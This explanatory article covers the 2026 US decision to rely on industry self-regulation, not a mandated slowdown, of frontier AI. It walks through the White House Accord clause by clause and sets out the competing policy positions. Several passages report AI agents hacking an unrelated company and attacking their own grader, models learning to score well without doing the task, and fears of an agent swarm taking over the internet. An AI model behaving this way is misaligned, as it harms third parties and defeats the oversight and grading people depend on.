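# Industry Self-Regulation and the US Decision Not to Require a Slowdown of Frontier AI

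## What a slowdown and self-regulation mean, and how the question arose in 2026

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower development of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The US government declined to impose a mandated slowdown, meaning a legal requirement that developers stop, delay or limit the training or release of these models. President Donald Trump's administration relied instead on self-regulation, meaning rules that companies write, apply and enforce on themselves, alone or as a group, without a legal duty to do so. The centrepiece of this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary commitment that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026.

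A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Anthropic (the maker of Claude, led by chief executive Dario Amodei), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT, led by Sam Altman), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all build them. Two years ago the public knew AI for looking up information and generating images. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the frontier models of late 2026 solve complex multistep problems on their own. The set of models that count as frontier changes as the technology advances, which complicates drafting a law. For example, a 2023 open letter set its threshold at systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is no longer near the frontier.

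Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. The Accord's name is misleading because its commitments apply to frontier models that exist now. Trump also directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Where development can slow down

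Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict an enormous body of text and other material. The run occupies a great deal of computing power, and starting it late delays everything that depends on it.

Further training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. This turns a text predictor into a model that can write software or work as an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. The model can also learn to score well without doing the task.

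AI companies often start using a model internally before the public hears of it. Staff write code and run experiments with it, and some of that work goes into the next model. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry, though he does not think AI can yet build its successor unaided. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

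Release is the stage that outsiders see. A developer may release a model to a small group of customers first and to everyone else later, or never.

The choice of stage matters because some dangers arise before release. Withholding a model from the public keeps it from people who would misuse it for a cyberattack, but does not stop it from misbehaving inside the company or speeding up work on its successor. The worst incident of summer 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was running itself, so a rule about release alone would not have covered it. Amodei's later legislative proposals therefore include risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as Common Dreams noted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

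### Pause, pacing and release delay

A pause is a complete stop to an activity, such as training new frontier models, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In 2026, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for just over two weeks before a limited release, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The open letter of 2023 asked for a much larger pause, in which every laboratory would stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, so people could learn little from them about how agents go wrong.

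Pacing means slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's version, companies continue training but take enough time to safeguard and align each model (alignment means making a system act according to human values and intent), and outside evaluators confirm that they did. A small but concrete example is a rule Anthropic adopted in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work may go ahead. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, objects that Anthropic alone decides which work falls into which category.

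It is less clear what speed pacing would be slower than. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour. On that reading, a paced industry could still move faster than it did in 2025. Amodei asks for more. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, though he adds that progress will still seem fast. One supporter of "a slowdown" may therefore want progress to be slower than it is today, while another only wants to avoid the speed that AI-assisted research would make possible.

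A release delay keeps a finished model from the public, but development of the next one may continue. On 28 September OpenAI said it had delayed its latest model because its researchers had voiced safety concerns, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI also paces itself by sometimes not training a model, and that the company needs to be able to make confident safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

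News coverage does not always distinguish between these terms. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model, the Business Times article *'Beyond our control'* first described a delayed release and only later a delay in pretraining. The difference matters because a developer that delays only the release already has a finished model it can use internally. Anthropic's delay is also a mixed case under the definitions above. The company stopped one activity until it was satisfied with its safety work, which looks like a pause, but it did so as part of a policy of pacing and had released new versions of two other models three weeks earlier.

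### From self-regulation to direct regulation

Under pure self-regulation, a company decides for itself what is safe and answers to no one outside. Its main instrument is a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended these "if-then" commitments as early versions that companies could try out and correct. He argued that nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write rigorous rules, and that waiting for such an understanding could take decades. His argument depends on companies being free to revise their frameworks, which also leaves them free to loosen them.

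Outside audits add independent scrutiny but no legal force. The Accord's signatories agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator, although Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, pointed out that the agreement provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, offer closer scrutiny. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors have a regulator's powers, whereas evaluators have so far worked at AI companies only by invitation.

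Further along the range, industry writes the rules and government backs them. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency. An AI counterpart has only been proposed, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, denies that the proposal is self-regulation. In remarks that the partisan site Freedom Bunker reproduced in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he argued that a body which reports to the government and approves models before release is simply a new regulator, and that the word "self" disguises this. Sacks is not a neutral source, but his distinction is sound. If the law lets a body block a model's release, it matters little that industry experts wrote the test.

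The last form is direct regulation, in which the government writes and enforces the rules. The United States has little of it for frontier AI at the federal level. The Commerce Department runs CAISSI (earlier called CAISI), a centre that tests advanced AI and sets standards for it, but an executive order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. That same month, the government banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the White House had to use export-control law because no AI-specific safety law existed. The administration has refused to set a general rule on the pace of AI development, even though it was willing to stop these particular models.

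States can also regulate, unless Congress preempts them by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. Amodei wants any federal statute on frontier safety to leave states free to go further in most areas, according to passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A mandated slowdown is at the direct-regulation end of this range, but other direct regulation, such as a law requiring companies to publish risk assessments, might not slow anyone down. A company can also slow down without any law. But an agreement among competitors to slow down together can break antitrust law. Amodei asked Washington for a waiver for this reason, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (2026). Some forms of self-regulation therefore need the government's permission.

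### From July to December 2026

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unconnected to their task. They also tried to break into the grader scoring their work. Amodei called the economic damage minimal and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Also in July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

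On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, though others in the industry dispute this. Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day.

Trump dismissed the idea on 13 September. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China pull ahead, according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 20 September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said a company that thought its technology unsafe could simply stop, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and he and the six executives signed the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and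 self-policing.

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November and will take control of Congress in 2027. AI-linked shares fell sharply that Thursday, which NDTV attributed to fears of closer scrutiny and slower expansion.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. According to Tech Trenches, the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. As of 4 December the Accord was still voluntary.

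### Three positions

The administration and its allies would let companies set their own pace, and do not object if a company chooses to slow down. KMUW reported that Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if what they saw in their laboratories was frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He and Trump oppose forcing companies to slow down, partly because they fear losing to China. Sacks also suspects that established companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals.

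Others want to pace development by law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause of AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants Congress to set speed limits and to give the government power to halt work on a model too powerful to contain. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved in the same direction on 30 November when they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stands somewhere between this group and the administration. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had established shared safety bars.

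The third position is a binding halt. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better. The ban would apply to AI above a certain level of capability, and because it is permanent, a company could not get it lifted by showing that its safeguards had become adequate for that level.

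## What the US government said and did in 2026

By 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed the Casar-Sanders ban or any other limit on the pace of frontier development. Most federal action came from the White House, alone or with the companies: several executive orders, a one-page agreement, and a task force that had not yet reported.

The administration set out its initial position before the summer's hacking incidents in a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of legislative proposals published by 1 July. According to the machine-written summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, the framework aims to promote innovation without creating new regulatory bodies and to preempt state AI laws.

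### The June order and the summer

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to do so. In June Trump used one to set up a voluntary process through which the government could examine frontier models before their public release. Developers could refuse to give officials this early access without breaking any rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought Trump was reacting to the cybersecurity risks of these models (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

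That same month, the government temporarily banned two Anthropic models under export-control law. It could therefore force a company to withdraw a model that officials already feared, but it had no general right to inspect models they knew little about. The voluntary process was meant to fill that gap, but it worked only to the extent that developers cooperated.

Over the summer the government and developers discussed voluntary standards for releasing models, but the Accord contains neither a release standard nor the government review that Trump had asked for in June. Crowell & Moring concluded that by September the White House had "apparently" moved from voluntary government scrutiny to what Trump called corporate "self-policing".

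Trump made similar statements that month. After dismissing Amodei's call for a slowdown, he announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he would hire an "AI czar", an informal title for an official who coordinates policy across agencies, and promised not to hinder or stifle the industry. "Rather, we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows!" he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. On 29 September he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the lunch, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The Accord came out of that meeting.

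### The Accord clause by clause

The Accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It opens by stating the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. This wording makes each company responsible for what it does itself, not for what the others do. The signatories do not promise to act together on the speed of development.

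The accord next sets out a general duty. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal processes to make sure that the technology "behaves as intended" and that they find and fix problems promptly. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, reproduced this wording and much of the rest of the document in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The text does not define a frontier model, so each company can decide for itself whether a model falls under the commitment. The signatories then agree to four layers of controls and audits.

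The base layer is internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The hacking clause is the most demanding in the document because it requires a particular result. If a signatory's AI agents broke into another firm's servers, the signatory would have broken this commitment however carefully it had followed its own procedures.

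The monitoring clause is much weaker. A company has to watch for dangerous capabilities, but the Accord sets no capability threshold at which it must add safeguards, delay a release, stop training or do anything else. The clause's list of areas also omits the use of AI to build more capable AI, although the phrase "areas like" would let a company include it.

An internal team is responsible for ensuring that the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. The word "empower" suggests that the team should have some authority over the engineers whose work it checks. But the text does not give the team the right to halt a training run, or require it to report to someone other than the executive in charge of that run.

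An outside auditor or evaluator then independently assesses the same question. An auditor typically examines records and procedures to see whether a company did what it claims to do, whereas an evaluator may test the model itself to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards work. A company can satisfy the clause with either one, and it chooses whom to hire, how often they visit and how much they see.

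The phrase "as intended" is a further weakness, because it makes the company's own intentions the standard for both the internal team and the outsider. Suppose a developer decides to review one in every thousand of its agents' work sessions for signs of hacking. If an auditor confirmed that the developer does this, the control would pass. The Accord does not require anyone outside the company to judge whether one in a thousand is enough, though a good auditor might raise the question anyway.

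An independent committee of the company's board of directors sits at the top. It receives reports from the internal teams and from the outside auditor or evaluator, and it must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. According to Business Standard, the aim is to stop safety from remaining a purely technical function deep inside an engineering organisation. The committee's power depends on who controls the board. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

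The design resembles the one used in corporate accounting. Large listed companies in the United States also have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But in accounting, the law requires all three, and a federal board inspects the auditors.

At the end of the document, the companies commit to meeting regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". These meetings could eventually produce a shared test or threshold, but the document sets no deadline for one and does not guarantee the government a place in the meetings. The signatories also write that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that each company is committed to the steps whether or not the law requires them.

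In the sentence about codification, "these steps" refers to the four layers of controls and audits. If Congress copied them into a statute word for word, the law would require companies to monitor their models and to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, but not to develop anything more slowly.

### Who signed and who did not

Trump signed the Accord, as did six company executives: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. All six are chief executives except Brockman, who is OpenAI's president. Trump's signature adds prestige but no legal force. Only the companies, not the government, make commitments in the text.

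Nvidia differs from the other five signatories because it mainly sells the chips on which they train their models. Several people at the meeting did not sign. According to Hindustan Times, they included Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the commitment is the most significant, because both develop AI models and rent out computing power on which other companies build theirs. Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment. That is roughly true of the companies at the frontier today, but the commitment won't cover companies that reach the frontier later unless they join.

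### What the Accord leaves out

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". A constitution normally sets up institutions and gives them powers, and the Accord does neither. Its main omissions are these:

- There are no penalties. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, pointed out, so a company that drops one of the layers faces no fine under it and loses no licence.
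- Nobody has the job of enforcing it. Trump said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work.
- Companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. The signatories write that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, yet the reports go to the company's own directors.
- There is no common test method. Two companies could run different tests for the same danger and both report success, and an outsider would have no way to compare the results.
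- Nothing limits the pace of development. A company could honour every clause while training larger models faster than before.

Critics and supporters largely agree on what the document contains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes independent evaluators and board oversight as sensible safeguards, but objects that nothing compels companies to adopt them. It argues that a pledge worded with "believe" and "should" will slow no one down as long as companies gain more from racing ahead than they lose when safety fails. The article is right about the incentives, but it slightly understates the strength of the wording, since the closing sentence plainly commits each company to the four layers. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed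 the Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The Accord could acquire some legal weight without any new law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, observes that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. In a negligence case, for example, a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable company would have. If a model caused damage and its developer had never hired an outside evaluator, the injured party could point to six competitors that had promised to do so. Those promises would be only one piece of evidence, and a court would weigh them only after the harm had occurred.

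### A new name and a 60-day deadline

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". He had been promoting "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence for a week. At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

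The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to rewrite older regulations or contracts. Private companies can still use any term, although Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Arnold & Porter noted that Trump mentioned no penalty.

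The order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, for now gives "super intelligence" the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The official American term therefore applies to frontier models but also to a great deal of software that no one would consider pausing, such as film recommendation services. This may confuse the debate over proposals like the Casar-Sanders bill, whose sponsors use the word in its older and much narrower sense.

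The order's deadline for draft legislation could matter later. Within 60 days, Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, had to send Trump a draft with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The draft had to include an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, a list of other statutes that would need amending, and recommendations for any further steps the president or the agencies would have to take.

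The 60 days ended on 28 November. No proposal had become public by 4 December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline. The order requires him to submit the draft to the president and, as Arnold & Porter noted, does not specify whether it will be made public.

Only Congress can change the statutory definition. A change could have considerable effects, because the definition determines which products fall under the laws that rely on it. A narrow definition based on the most capable systems could one day help legislators write rules for frontier models alone, but it could also exclude simpler systems from laws that now cover them. The order contains no instruction to regulate, and it describes the technology's opportunities at length without mentioning its risks.

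### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal AI policy, and put Jay Clayton in charge of it. This made Clayton the AI czar Trump had promised in September, a role vacant since David Sacks resigned in March. Clayton also remained Director of National Intelligence, overseeing the US intelligence agencies.

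Clayton is a lawyer with no background in AI research. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. The agency brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to the official biography cited in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump has not announced any regulatory powers for Clayton's new organisation.

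The Force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force has to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. If the count began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

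The signs so far suggest that the report will not recommend binding rules, though it still might. The Force's charter calls for addressing threats from AI while preventing overregulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. On 30 September, before he got the job, Clayton told CNBC that he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models because other countries would carry on while the United States backed away. He added that consumer-protection law, product-liability law and the Justice Department could already deal with harms from AI.

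These existing laws give the government some authority, and Ferguson's agency enforces some of them. But they apply mostly after a product has hurt someone or a company has misled its customers. They do not give officials a routine way to examine a frontier model before its developer starts using it.

Clayton's comparisons point towards more regulation than the administration has proposed. In the same interview he said that the United States had promoted aviation and safety at the same time, and that the SEC under him had promoted both investment and investor protection. Both examples involve binding rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the federal government in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft, and companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their finances by law. If Clayton means the comparison literally, his report could recommend something similar for frontier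 models, but he may only mean that safety and growth are compatible.

### Trump on guardrails, September to November

In September Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI, but by November he was saying that he did not mind them. His tone had changed, and his view may have changed too, but the word "guardrails" is too vague to tell. It can mean an internal control that a company chooses for itself or a law that forbids the release of an unsafe model. Trump had already endorsed voluntary guardrails by signing the Accord, so he could accept the word in November without moving any closer to a binding rule.

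News reports of his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit that month leave a similar uncertainty, because some say he opposed "robust" regulation of AI and others say "globalist" regulation. The first would mean he is against strong rules wherever they come from, while the second would mean he objects to rules made by international bodies and might still sign an American law. The speech is therefore weak evidence for either reading. What he has signed is a better guide, and none of the executive orders described above puts a binding safety duty on AI developers.

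### Congress and the midterm elections

A bill on government review of frontier models reportedly stalled in Congress on 29 September, the same day as the Accord. It would have legally required the kind of review that Trump requested in June. Mandatory review would not necessarily slow development much. The effect would depend on how long reviewers could take and whether a company had to wait for their approval.

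The public appears to want more than the Accord offers. Hindustan Times cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. The poll does not show how many of them would accept slower progress in return, or how much the issue affected their votes in November.

Democrats won the midterms, but Republicans keep control of Congress until the new one convenes in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Casar, Sanders and the sponsors of mandatory review would have to reintroduce theirs. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and can schedule votes, call executives to testify and demand documents from companies that have so far chosen what to disclose. The Super Intelligence Force's report should arrive about four weeks after the new Congress convenes.

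Passing a law is harder because Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law limiting the pace of AI before January 2029 would therefore need his signature or many Republican votes. A law based on the Accord's four layers looks more attainable, since Trump and the heads of the leading companies have already endorsed them.

### What the government has declined to require

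The administration's refusal to require a slowdown is narrower than some of its rhetoric suggests. The administration has not forbidden companies to slow down or given up its power to act against a particular model. The table shows the status of each measure as of 4 December 2026.

| Measure | Has the government required it? | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| A pause, or a limit on the pace of training or release | No. Trump and Clayton have both opposed stopping development. | Companies may slow down by their own choice. |
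| Government review before release | No. The process Trump set up in June is voluntary. | Congress could make review mandatory. |
| Outside audits and board oversight | No. Six companies have promised them. | The Accord's signatories accept that a law may make sense later. |
| A new federal regulator | No. The White House framework is against new regulatory bodies. | Trump has considered a 10-member safety committee, with unknown powers. |
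| Withdrawal of a specific model | Yes, in June, for two Anthropic models. | Officials could use export-control law again. |

Only the June ban directly restricted what a company could offer its customers. The government could expand audits, reviews and oversight and still let companies set the pace of development. For instance, a law requiring an outside audit would slow a developer only if the auditor's findings could delay training or release, and neither Trump nor Clayton has proposed giving auditors that power.

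## The case for leaving the pace to the companies

Most opponents of a mandated slowdown accept some rules for AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants "rules and guardrails" but calls slowing AI development an "impossible endeavor", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Kratsios has said that complete deregulation would also deprive the public of some of AI's benefits, because people adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. He favours separate rules for each sector, as Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported. Opponents agree that the government should not set the pace of development, but their reasons differ and sometimes conflict.

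### A company can stop on its own

The simplest argument is that a company worried about its own technology can stop without being forced to. Kratsios made this argument on Fox News on 20 September, 凤凰网 reported. It assumes that developers see a danger before anyone else, control their own training and releases, and have good reason to act on what they see. If all of this is true, a legal duty to slow down adds little besides cost.

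Zuckerberg has done the most to defend the assumption about motives. On 15 September he wrote that every laboratory has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that users will reject agents that do not follow their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. He therefore expects trustworthiness to become a selling point (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). His example was Meta's own agent, Muse, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to wait.

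Huang made a similar case the same day. The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI* reported him saying that if a product is not going to be safe, a company should "take a pause and make sure you get it right", and that the market already gives it reason to do so. Huang otherwise wants the industry to go "as fast as we can", he said in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He sees no conflict between speed and safety, because in his view no company should ship a product before it is ready. Sacks was blunter in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He added that laboratories that cannot make their products safe should step aside for people who can.

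The events of 2026 partly support them. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed a model or its training, and no law required them to.

But if one company stops, the public still faces the risks from the others. Amodei said in September that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough, Garekar reported. He had already said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves, according to Fortune's *david sacks warns america could lose the ai race because of pessimism* (2026). In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said companies know that guardrails are necessary but don't want to adopt them alone and lose to a competitor that has none.

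If five companies are training equally dangerous models and the most cautious one stops, the other four are still training theirs, and the cautious company's customers and staff may move to them. Sacks's advice to step aside has the same drawback. The companies that kept going would be the ones most confident in their own safety work, whether or not that work is good.

Zuckerberg's market incentive also works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Customers notice when an agent ignores their instructions, but they may never learn that it broke into someone else's servers while doing the job.

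### Existing law already reaches the harms

In a post on 14 September, Trump claimed that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (quoted in NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Kratsios likewise said that it had enough tools and had used them before. The reasoning is that most of the harms people fear from AI are already crimes or grounds for a lawsuit. Hacking is illegal whatever software the hacker uses. Under product-liability law, a company that sells a defective product may have to compensate people injured by it. A developer that expects to pay for harm has reason to prevent it and can look for the cheapest method that works, whereas a detailed regulation might force the same method on everyone.

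Sacks goes further, arguing that licensing could make companies less careful. In a post reproduced in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he told the laboratories to stop pretending that they need an approval process that "supersedes product liability". His worry has some basis in American law, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law suits over its safety. If a licence for an AI model had the same effect, injured people could lose their right to sue, and the developer would lose one of its reasons for caution. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that a licence is no defence.

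Officials can evidently win large concessions from these companies without a new law. The strongest example is the action the government took against Anthropic in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign persons, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of export-control law directly against AI models. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted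 partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

But their win concerned who could use finished models. As News Anyway describes it, the order restricted access to two models but did not stop Anthropic from training their successors. Criminal law has a different gap, because the main federal hacking statute applies to people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. If an agent breaks in and no employee meant it to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

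Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. The owners of a $1 trillion company face the same maximum loss whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters, which advocates of a slowdown worry about most. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that AI companies need stronger incentives to prevent harm.

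Relying on emergency powers also causes problems for the companies. Anthropic said the June order rested on a misunderstanding about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". With a published rule, a developer would at least know in advance what it must do to keep its model on sale.

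### Regulators know too little, and rules age

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. They see the failed experiments and unreleased versions, while officials mostly see what companies choose to show them. Legislators may also take years to pass a law and years more to amend it, and the technology changes in the meantime. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress "races in" with an emergency session to regulate AI, the country will lose to China. He would rather technology companies took the lead on safety. Huang calls safety "an engineering problem". He argues that there is less need for new law because people build AI systems and can therefore control them, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

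Rules about computing power show how quickly a threshold can go out of date. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to identify the most capable systems. Developers have since found that a model can solve harder problems if it works on each one for longer, which a count of training operations does not measure. A required slowdown based on the same threshold could have missed some of the models it was meant to cover. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

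Sacks adds that there is too little evidence of danger to justify a rule. On 8 June he compared alarm over AI to alarm over climate change and said there was "very little evidence to support it", though he was open to more, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He made a partial exception for cybersecurity, describing Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month, but in September Sacks still thought the reaction was becoming "a panic" and that companies could manage the risks.

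He also told the laboratories, "I don't see what you see in the lab." That is a good reason for him not to write detailed rules for them, but it is an equally good reason not to be confident that their fears are exaggerated. Officials are ignorant partly because the policy he defends lets developers refuse to show them a model before release. A law requiring disclosure would take little technical foresight to write and would give officials some of the knowledge they lack.

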